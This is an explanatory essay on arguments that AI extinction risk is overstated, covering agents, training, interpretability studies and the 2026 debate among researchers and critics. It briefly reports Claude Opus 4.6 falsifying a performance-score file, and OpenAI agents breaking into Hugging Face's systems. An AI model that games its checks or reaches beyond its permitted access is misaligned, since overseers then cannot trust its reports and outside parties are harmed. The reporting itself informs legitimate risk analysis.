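# Arguments that the dangers of AI are overstated: general intelligence, autonomous agents and bioweapons

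## What is disputed, and the terms needed to follow it

Some AI researchers, including some at the leading companies, warn that AI could cause a catastrophe. Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death or social collapse. Existential risk is the narrower risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Sceptics think these dangers are overstated, though many of them believe AI does other serious harm, and some want governments to regulate it far more tightly. Their best-known arguments are that current and near-future systems cannot become generally intelligent, cannot act dangerously on their own and cannot enable a novice to make a biological weapon.

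Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions differ enough that people disagree about whether it already exists. Superintelligence is a hypothetical system far better than people at nearly every such task. People who expect superintelligence soon often think it will come through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems, which then speed up development further.

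### Language models, harnesses and agents

Most of the systems in dispute are built around a language model. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and returns a probability for every word or word fragment (token) that might come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model assigns most of the probability to "Paris". A small program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model. Repeating this produces sentences and then pages.

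The first stage of training is next-token prediction. The probability the model gives to a whole text is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token in turn, p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) and so on. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network so that this product rises for text that people have written.

Developers then usually train the model further, often by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a scorer grades each one, and the training procedure makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely, whether or not a person would have written the same words. The scorer may be a person, a second model that imitates people's ratings, or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Suppose a model tries a mathematics problem a hundred times and gets it right five times. The procedure raises the probability of the steps taken in those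 five attempts, and the model may get it right eight times in the next round.

A model alone only turns text into probabilities. To do more, it needs a harness, the program around it that gives it tools, memory and permissions. A harness is ordinary code. A speaker at the World Science Festival described it as loops, conditionals and Python interpreters, and credited it with most of the progress of the past couple of years.

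An agent is a language model run in a loop by a program called a harness. The harness sends the model a goal and a list of tools. The model's output names an action in an agreed format, such as a command to open a file. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, until the output marks the task as finished or the budget runs out. One sentence from a user can start a process that runs for hours. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* contrasts ChatGPT in a browser window, which answers questions, with agents that run Twitter accounts or vending machines.

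### Four meanings of "overstated"

A person who calls the danger overstated may mean that it is impossible, far off, improbable, or real but taking attention from problems that deserve it more. People easily shift between these meanings, but an argument for one often doesn't support another. The following invented numbers illustrate the difference by giving the chance that AI kills everyone, as a worried researcher and four sceptics might estimate it.

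| View | By 2036 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Worried researcher | 10% | 20% |
| "Impossible" | 0% | 0% |
| "Far off" | 0% | 20% |
| "Improbable" | 0.5% | 1% |
| "Wrong priority" | 10% | 20% |

Sceptics who think the danger is far off agree with worried researchers that AI could become dangerous this century, but doubt that it will in the next ten years. The two groups therefore disagree about when to start preparing.

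A sceptic who puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 1% rather than 20% has lowered the estimate twentyfold. In a world of about eight billion people, a 20% chance comes to 1.6 billion deaths on average, and a 1% chance comes to 80 million. Such averages are a crude guide when the probabilities are guesses. Even so, lowering the estimate from 20% to 1% does not by itself justify doing nothing.

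The last sceptic accepts every number in the worried researcher's row. She may think that nobody knows how to lower the 20%, but that a law against AI-assisted fraud would work this year. Her argument is about what effort can achieve, so a more alarming forecast would not by itself refute it.

The meanings also require different evidence. A model's failure at some task today supports "far off" but adds very little support for "impossible", which requires a reason why no later system could succeed.

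Real forecasts vary about as widely as the invented ones. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) gives two examples. In 2023, nine expert forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%. A study of 89 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) and other experts put the chance of extinction by the end of this century at 0.38%, and of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the population at 2.1%. Some of the gap arises because the dates and events differ, but the extra century probably doesn't explain all of it. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, but also that predictions "are all over the place because we are clueless". Her second remark is hard to reconcile with her first, because if nobody has a clue, 0.38%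 is as much a guess as 30.5%.

### Noah Smith's case of 2023

The economics writer Noah Smith made an early and unusually clear version of the sceptical case in *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race*, posted on his blog, Noahpinion, in March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. (LLM stands for large language model.) He listed the ways humanity could die out quickly, including nuclear war, bioweapons, mass suicide and extermination by robots, and looked for a way a chatbot could cause each one. He found none that he thought plausible. His argument has four main premises.

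1. Language models only produce text. Smith compared them to the gag of a fake hand in a sleeve. People who see the hand assume an arm, and people who have a good conversation with a program assume that the rest of human intelligence lies behind it. The models of the time could not do physics or play Go, and engineers had to build a different system for each such job.
2. They act only when prompted. People take in sights, sounds and their own thoughts all the time, and so can act spontaneously. A language model runs when somebody types something. Smith doubted that one left running would do anything except pile up more text.
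3. Any weapon knowledge they teach is already published. A model that gives the right method for making a weapon has it from the web, books or papers, where a determined searcher would have found it anyway. Terrorists might get their answers twice as fast, which Smith thought would make no difference to existential risk.
4. Weapons and robots are not run by text. A launch system that waited on a chatbot's paragraph would be a silly design. Anyone reckless enough to hand nuclear weapons to software would choose a quantitative algorithm with other inputs, and that danger exists with or without language models.

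The one gap Smith saw was that a model might persuade people to destroy themselves, but he answered that cults, despots and social media already do this. If persuasion can defeat the safeguards on nuclear weapons or pathogens, he argued, some human fanatic will eventually defeat them. He added that a rogue chatbot would have to ask for genocide almost at once, because any smaller outrage would put everyone on guard.

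Smith's conclusion is narrower than the title of his post suggests. He wrote that AGI, if it ever exists, "might indeed kill us all", and he denied only that language models are AGI or clearly lead to it. His position was therefore close to "impossible" for the chatbots of 2023, but he left the question open for later systems. A reader objected under the post that almost nobody in AI safety feared the chatbots themselves, and that the fear was about what they implied for the next systems.

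The premises also differ in how long they were likely to last. Two of them, that a model waits for a prompt and that nobody steers a robot with text, described what engineers had chosen to build by early 2023. Smith conceded this about the first, writing that engineers "might be able to change this". The premise that a model can teach only what is already in print is a claim about knowledge, so a new harness would not affect whether it is true. Smith later withdrew part of his case.

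### The dispute of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude. He had spent three years on pretraining, the large first stage of a model's training, mostly at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In a thread on X he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported that his post had more than 125 million views. He had been at Anthropic for four months and told the news site Axios that he left before any of his shares vested. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he worried about what the pressure to race would do later.

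Two Anthropic researchers publicly backed Coxon. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that Samuel Marks supported him, writing in a personal capacity. Evan Hubinger leads the company's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade", and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Newspapers soon combined Coxon's claim with Hubinger's. The Irish Times, for example, reported a chance of more than 10% by 2030, although Coxon had given no probability for the end of the decade and Hubinger's probability covered the years to 2036.

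According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Hubinger said that current models are not an extinction threat, and Coxon told CNN that the worst they could do was perhaps hack into something and cause a lot of damage to infrastructure. Both men fear a successor that improves itself faster than people can supervise it, so showing that today's chatbots cannot end humanity does not answer their concern.

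Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, replied within two days. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepted Coxon as a witness to what people inside the laboratories think, but doubted that those people know much about how the world works outside them. He wrote that superintelligence is "not true yet, though presumably true eventually". Even if it existed and wanted to take over, he argued, someone would still have to explain how motive and intelligence would lead to the death of every human being, and he has never seen this done with any sophistication. He therefore considers the danger far off, and improbable even once superintelligence exists. He does think that AI is already doing damage and that the concentration of power in a few AI companies is highly dangerous. *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless'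 technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reported that in October he predicted AI will cost human lives and objected that self-policing by the industry leaves infrastructure vulnerable.

The computer scientist Cal Newport writes in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible, and that if it is, many key innovations are still needed. Despite the title, he does not claim that superintelligence is impossible. The harm he accepts is what he calls "cyber mayhem", such as an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Newport blames the experimenters, who in his account took a common tool, removed its restrictions and ran it with poor containment, much as if a company had sent a fleet of experimental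 self-driving cars onto the interstate. He wants outside intervention because he does not expect the companies to reform themselves.

Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, entered the dispute when the blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) and called most of the doom scenarios "preposterous", beginning with the machine that turns human bodies into paperclips. Alexander answered his arguments one by one in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, and Pinker returned to the subject in November. The risks that Pinker takes seriously are bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without adequate constraints, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news item that relays an English-language report on his letter. He recommends careful safety engineering, with independent oversight and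 human control. According to the same item, he admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them.

Other sceptics fit the four meanings more neatly. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, fits "improbable". He and his colleagues studied human extinction by nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), they concluded that such threats "cannot be ruled out" but that anyone trying to cause extinction would have to overcome significant constraints.

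Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, argues about which dangers should come first. Prospect quotes him as saying that rules built around "a future fantasy" lose sight of where the real power lies. The magazine itself lists lost jobs, energy-hungry data centres and the industry's political influence among the real harms. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, in Breakthrough Journal, dismisses estimates of the odds of extinction but insists that software need not be autonomous "to do terrible damage". Marx's *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* accuses the companies of having a commercial motive for promoting that belief.

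Among those worried about AI, Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three, according to Pinker (2026) in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his part in developing the technology, puts it at 10 to 20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. The same article reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned in November that people could lose control of self-improving systems.

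Commentators also disagree about how AI researchers as a whole view the risk of extinction. The Korea Times editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) cites three large reports as showing that extinction scenarios are far from an expert consensus. Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, over half of whom gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Alexander takes a side in the debate, but the two claims are compatible, since a researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance also thinks it will probably not happen.

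## The argument that language models only complete text

Noah Smith's premise that language models only talk is one form of a common argument. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes the view that these models are sophisticated autocomplete as conventional wisdom in some quarters. If this is right, a language model has no plans or aims, however well it writes. Judging the argument requires knowing what a network can learn from training on text.

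### How next-token prediction works

Given "The capital of France is", the network first computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

During training, a program then looks up the token that really comes next and computes a penalty, the loss:

loss = −ln p(true next token)

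If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. Because logarithms turn products into sums, lowering the total loss over a text is the same as raising the probability the model gives the whole text.

Next, the program works out how a small change to each number inside the network would affect the loss, then adjusts each number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. When "Paris" has a probability of 0.8, training pushes its score up with a strength of 0.2 (one minus its probability) and pushes every other token's score down in proportion to that token's probability. The program repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

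A model can learn "Paris" by heart, because countless documents contain the fact. "347 times 286 equals" is a different sort of text. The answer is 99,242, and we can suppose that no document in the training data contains this product. (Models usually split such a number into several tokens, but the losses add up, so it does no harm to treat it as one guess.)

| What the model can work out | Candidates left | Probability of 99,242 | Loss |
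|---|---|---|---|
| Rough size of the answer | 1,000 | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| Also the last digit (7 × 6 = 42, so 2) | 100 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| Also the last two digits (42) | 10 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| The whole product, almost surely | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The formula for the loss doesn't include multiplication, but each piece of a method for multiplying lowers the loss, so training strengthens any part of the network that carries out one of those pieces. Memorizing answers can't replace the method as the numbers get longer. A large network could perhaps store the products of all 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers if it saw them all, but there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers.

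Training is not guaranteed to find the method, and early language models were bad at multiplication. The example supports only the claim that if a model reliably predicts products it has never seen, it has some way of calculating them, even if that way is unlike any taught in school.

### The argument and its best versions

Set out in premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. A language model's training task is to predict text.
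2. A system has only the abilities that its training task names.
3. The task of predicting text does not name understanding, planning or aims.
4. So a language model has no understanding, plans or aims.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that a system has only the abilities mentioned in the description of its task, which seems false as a general rule. Natural selection favours leaving descendants, yet it produced humans, who can do algebra. The serious versions of the argument therefore give a more specific reason why text cannot supply the abilities that language models are said to lack.

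*Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, argues that a language pairs forms with meanings, and that a learner who receives only the forms cannot recover the meanings. They imagine two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, and one day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well. Then the other islander writes that a bear is chasing her and she has only some sticks, and asks what to do. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick and can't connect the words to anything, so it can't give useful advice. In an appendix, Bender and Koller gave the bear message and some simple sums to GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI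 model, which handled both badly.

The octopus has much less to learn from than a modern model. It overhears two people chatting, whereas a chatbot's training data include advice on bear attacks, zoology textbooks and manuals of mechanics. Current chatbots give sensible answers to the bear message. Bender and Koller could reply that such a chatbot has only seen more text and still doesn't know what a bear is. They may be right, but the danger depends on whether the advice works. If a system can lack "understanding" in this sense and still give working advice on unfamiliar problems, we can infer little about what it can do from its lack of understanding.

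In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave the debate its best-known phrase. They wrote that a language model haphazardly stitches together linguistic forms from its training data, using probabilities of how they combine, "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". They argued that its text is not grounded in an intent to communicate, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. They also cited experiments in which researchers removed accidental cues from tests of language understanding and found that models had been relying on those cues.

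"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also explains why machine text persuades people. When we listen to somebody, we build up a picture of what the speaker believes and wants, and use it to fill in what the words leave out. We do the same with machine text, so much of its coherence comes from us. The paper warns of biased text, extremist propaganda that is cheap to produce, and translations that are fluent but wrong. In one case, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

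Some of the parrot paper's three denials are easier to check than others. People may never agree on whether a machine can intend to communicate. But whether it contains a model of the world is partly an empirical question, and researchers have learned a good deal about it since 2021 by studying the inner workings of language models.

Walid Saba, in *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?*, a post on the blog of *Communications of the ACM*, applied this kind of reasoning directly to catastrophic risk. Saba, then at Northeastern University, called language models a monumental achievement that refutes many old claims about the impossibility of machine intelligence. He still thought it silly to fear them. His argument is unusually explicit:

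1. To be dangerous in its own right, as opposed to merely causing damage like a hurricane, a system must pursue a harmful goal through a plan.
2. A plan consists of subgoals g₁, g₂, …, gₙ.
3. Before moving on to g₂, the system must know that it has achieved g₁.
4. To know that, it must be able to tell what is true now that was not true before.
5. A language model cannot tell what is true, so it cannot carry out the plan.

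The argument goes wrong about what is needed to move from one subgoal to the next. This requires a reliable check on whether the step worked, but not a general ability to tell truth from falsehood or what Saba calls a mental state of knowing. A thermostat checks whether the room is warm enough without having beliefs about it. When a language model runs as an agent, the harness returns the result of each action, so if the subgoal was to create a file, the next input contains either the file's name or an error message. The model has to tell these apart, which is far easier than judging whether an arbitrary sentence from the web is true.

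Saba's point holds as a point about reliability. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, an agent judges each one correctly 95% of the time, and one misjudged step ruins the plan. The agent then succeeds about 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 82% of the time. Long plans are hard for error-prone systems, but they get easier as the error rate falls. Saba's claim that language models on their own "can never be harmful" is much stronger, and it is hard to reconcile with the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

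### What researchers found inside the models

The first well-known test used Othello, a board game in which players place discs on a grid and flip their opponent's. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network of the same general type as GPT on lists of moves from Othello games. The network was trained only to predict the next move and never received the rules or a picture of the board, but the moves it predicted were almost always legal. The researchers then trained a second, simple network, which could accurately read the state of each square from the first network's internal activity. To find out whether the first network used this internal representation of the board, they edited the representation, in effect changing the colour of a disc. The network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the edited board.

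The Othello result shows that predicting sequences of symbols can produce an internal model of what the symbols describe. Bender, Gebru and colleagues had treated the nature of the training data as ruling this out. The result doesn't show that a chatbot has a good model of our world, because Othello is a tiny, closed system and the researchers built the model for this one game.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's commercial chatbot Claude 3.5 Haiku. They approximated its workings with 30 million "features", units that often respond to a recognisable concept, and traced which features drove which outputs. Then they strengthened or weakened features in the original model to see whether the output changed as expected.

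In one of their tests, the researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the first word of the new line. If the model improvised one word at a time, they would be expected to become active only near the end. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it. They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and in 70% of cases the model ended its line with the inserted word.

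Training a model to predict the next token favors planning in this way. Poets choose their words to set up a rhyme, so a model that has already predicted the rhyme will better predict the words before it.

The same paper describes a real counterpart to the multiplication example. To add 36 and 59, the model follows two routes at once. In one, it estimates that the sum is near 92. In the other, it works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they give 95. The model also used some of this arithmetic to complete a bibliography. Its feature for "6 plus 9" became active when it had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced "6 plus 9" with "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998.

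These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues found planned rhymes in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method gave them a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call the cases existence proofs. The cases are enough to refute the claim that a next-token predictor cannot plan ahead, but they don't show how often or how far ahead models plan.

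In July 2026 some of the same researchers published a more systematic study. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal activity linked to words that a model could say but has not said. A model passes its text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers h for every token. The researchers measured how a small change in that list affects the final layer, from which the model's output comes:

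J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final layer, token t′) / ∂h(layer ℓ, token t)

Here t′ is the same token as t or a later one, and the average is over a thousand prompts. Averaging picks out activity that makes a word more likely in general, whatever the model is writing. Applying J(ℓ) to the activity at any layer gives a ranked list of words.

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. Partway through the layers, the list contains "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" and changed nothing else, the answer became 6. If the model had only memorised that web-spinners go with the number eight, the swap should not have changed its answer this way. Across 50 questions with a hidden middle step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time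 in both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The "ant" pattern might contain a trace of "six", in which case the swap itself would supply the answer. To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly, and found that replacing the middle step took effect earlier, by about 17% of the model's depth. For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 reached the top of the list in turn, followed by the answer, 49.

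One swap could also change several answers. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Swaps were less reliable across a wider set of subjects, working in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They worked best for countries and worst for number words. The method can also miss concepts that need more than one token. These patterns are only part of how the model works, and the researchers found that they account for less than a tenth of the variation in its internal activity.

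Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds that the patterns already exist after pretraining, before anyone has trained the model to act as an assistant. Next-token prediction was therefore enough to produce them.

Most of this evidence comes from a company studying its own products, though there has been some outside scrutiny. Anthropic released code for the method, and *J-Space*, a walkthrough on Hugging Face's site, attempts to reproduce a small example on an open model. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, discussed the work with one of its authors over several rounds, and the report changed during that time, partly in response to their questions. The experiments do not settle whether Claude has any subjective experience. A sceptic who thinks "understanding" requires such experience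 can still argue that the model doesn't understand, but that argument no longer supports the conclusion that it cannot plan or reason.

### Training on results

The premise that a language model's training task is to predict text is also out of date. It describes pretraining. Reinforcement learning uses a different loss, though a simple version of it looks much like the old one:

pretraining: −ln p(text that a person wrote)

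reinforcement learning: −(score − average score) × ln p(text that the model wrote)

If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the model that gets a mathematics problem right in five of a hundred attempts has an average score of 0.05. Training weights each attempt by its score minus this average. Correct attempts get a weight of +0.95 and become more likely, while wrong ones get −0.05 and become slightly less likely. Training favours an odd method over the textbook one if the odd method gets the right answer more often.

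The model still produces text one token at a time, but its training now selects for correct answers or programs that pass their tests. "It predicts the next word" therefore describes only the format of the output. This training works best where results can be checked automatically, and many valuable tasks have no such check.

Later training also changes what happens inside the model. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user mentions a dangerous dose of medication, apparently without knowing it is dangerous. In the pretrained model, "WARNING" appears in the list of internal words only once the model starts its reply, but after the later training it appears while the model is still reading the message.

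It is harder to say whether all this gives a model aims. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, written while he was working on safety at OpenAI, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks what ChatGPT's goal is. One could say that it is to be friendly, helpful and inoffensive, or to minimise its loss in predicting the next token, or both, or neither. Aaronson takes reassurance from the possibility that powerful AI may not pursue any single goal as obsessively as the machines in doom scenarios do. But his uncertainty is also a reason to doubt the confident claim that a language model has no aims at all. A system trained on results will often behave as though it wanted them, and whether it really does may matter little to anyone in its way.

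### What remains of the argument

Several of the sceptics' observations are correct, even though their general conclusion is not. Language models make up facts, and the formula for the loss helps explain why. Suppose the training data mention a minor Victorian botanist but never give her year of birth. The best prediction spreads the probability over the plausible years, perhaps fifty of them at 2% each. The program that picks tokens then has to pick one year, and the sentence reads the same whether or not that year is right. Reinforcement learning doesn't automatically fix this. If a scorer gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing is the better policy.

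However, not all false output is an innocent guess. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked it to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the file containing the score instead. As it wrote the false values, "manipulation" appeared among its internal words. One word is weak evidence of an intention, but it fits badly with Saba's view that nothing inside such a model distinguishes true from false.

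Models also lack direct contact with the world. All their information comes from text, images or other data that somebody recorded or a tool returned. A model that can run a program and read the error message is better placed than the octopus, but it has still never picked up a stick, and written sources are poor at conveying skills people learn by working with their hands.

Smith's image of the fake hand in the sleeve has held up best. Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the strongest word-linked patterns at every point in a text. The model still wrote fluently, classified the mood of a passage and found facts in a document about as well as before. But its score on multi-step reasoning fell to nearly zero, and it became worse at summaries and rhymes than a much smaller intact model. Someone who had a short, casual chat with the damaged model might not notice the damage.

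A model's fluent explanation of its own reasoning deserves the same caution. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. People explain addition this way, and the model had learned the explanation from their writing. It had actually reached 95 by combining a rough estimate with a separate calculation of the last digit.

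## The argument that language models will not become generally intelligent

A model can plan a rhyme, or work out an unstated step in a question, and still fall far short of general intelligence. Many sceptics accept that language models reason to some extent, but think they lack something that more text and computing power won't provide. If they are right, any catastrophe that requires a far more capable system can't happen without a new invention.

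### What counts as AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The Live Science essay *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god*, by a physicist who helped set up an AI institute at the University of Surrey, uses a stricter definition that includes consistent reasoning, long-term planning, getting facts right and performing reliably outside the training data.

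In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, a former Google software engineer, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets.

A system could practise every common office job on millions of graded examples and learn to prepare accounts and draft contracts better than most professionals. The same system might need 100,000 games of a newly invented board game to play as well as a child does after ten. If office work makes up most of the economically valuable work, this system would be an AGI by OpenAI's definition but would do badly on Chollet's measure. A system that masters any new game in ten rounds but knows no law or accounting would have the opposite result.

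Real systems show some of the same unevenness. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which leading models played a complex board game 30 times and did not improve, even though they kept notes on what they had learned. One of them, Claude Opus 4.8, can debug a cluster of rented processors without help.

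### What the sceptics think is missing

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models lack a model of the world learned from perception. Such a model predicts how a possible action would change the present state of the world. A system with a good world model can plan by predicting the results of different sequences of actions and choosing the sequence with the best result. A toddler who expects a cup to fall when pushed off a table already has a simple world model.

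LeCun supports this with a calculation, which he gave in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. The training text of a large model came to about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person around 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain 20 million bytes per second, the total is:

16,000 × 3,600 × 20,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

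The child has therefore received more than fifty times as much data. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun proposed training systems to predict an abstract description of what happens next. Nobody can predict how every leaf beside a road will move, but a driver only needs to predict where the cars will go. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* reported in September 2026 that he still calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

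The calculation is weaker than it looks because most visual input repeats what the eye received a moment earlier, and children born blind grow up generally intelligent without any. The Othello network also built a model of a board it had never seen. LeCun is still right that text leaves out some physical knowledge, since people rarely write down things like how a wet plate feels when it starts to slip. That is a serious problem for a kitchen robot, but a smaller one for a system that works entirely through a computer.

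Marcus raised an older objection in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998). He described a simple neural network that learns to copy binary numbers from even examples only, all of which end in 0. The network copies 0110 correctly, but when given the odd number 0111, it also produces 0110. A person would infer the rule "copy the number", but the network learns "copy the first three digits, then write 0", which fits the training examples equally well.

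Marcus thinks that much larger networks have the same weakness, and that enormous training sets hide it. The usual reply is that if the training data cover almost everything people have written, few tasks fall outside them. That reply is hard to check, because the companies don't publish their data. A model can also avoid the copying problem by writing a short program and having the harness run it. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), Marcus treats such tools as the kind of hybrid he has long recommended. He may deserve the credit, but a weakness that a code interpreter fixes no longer limits what the whole system can do.

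Chollet argues that a high score on a task reveals little about a system's intelligence unless we also know how much practice went into it, because a developer with enough examples and computing power can train a system to do almost any fixed task well. People still look remarkable by this standard, since a teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours.

Newport adds that simply making language models larger "won't be nearly enough", but doesn't name the missing innovations in his essay. Live Science mentions reliability and continuous learning among the unsolved problems. Continuous learning is perhaps the clearest example, because the numbers inside a language model normally stay fixed after training. An agent can keep notes during a job, but doing the job doesn't change those numbers. A new employee, by contrast, is usually better at the work after six months.

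### Apple's puzzles

The best-known experimental evidence for these doubts is *The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper by Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They tested reasoning models, which developers train to write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles: the Tower of Hanoi, a game of jumping checkers, a river crossing and rearranging stacked blocks. The researchers could make each puzzle harder by adding pieces without changing the rules, and a simulator checked every move.

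Ordinary language models did as well as the reasoning models or better on the easiest puzzles, but the reasoning models were ahead at medium difficulty. Beyond a certain difficulty, the accuracy of both fell to zero. As the reasoning models approached that level, they also wrote out less of their working, although they had plenty of room left. When the researchers put a correct method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same size of puzzle. Marcus discussed the results in his essay *A knockout blow for LLMs?*.

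The test's design caused part of the collapse. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens, at about 10 per move |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

The models could write about 64,000 tokens, so a complete answer for 15 discs would not fit. Alex Lawsen made this objection in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which lists the Claude model Opus as a co-author. He also pointed out that the river crossing has no solution for six or more pairs of travellers if the boat holds three people, yet the Apple team marked those cases as failures. When he asked models for a program that would print the moves for 15 discs, they wrote one. Lawsen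 later said that he had written the paper as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but his point about the unsolvable crossings is correct.

The output limit doesn't explain all the failures. Marcus noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always failed with eight discs, where the solution needs only a few thousand tokens. The same model could solve the five-disc version, which takes 31 moves, but failed a solvable river crossing that takes 11. Marcus's theory predicts this pattern, because solutions to the Tower of Hanoi are common on the web, while this version of the river crossing is much rarer.

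The study therefore found that the models of early 2025 were unreliable at long, exact procedures when they had no tools. Many people would also make a mistake somewhere in 255 moves without a board. The results do not show that later models, or the same models with a code interpreter, have the same limitation.

### The tests that models have since passed

Chollet designed ARC-AGI, a test first released in 2019, to measure the efficiency he cares about. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Because the rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, memorising old solutions should help very little.

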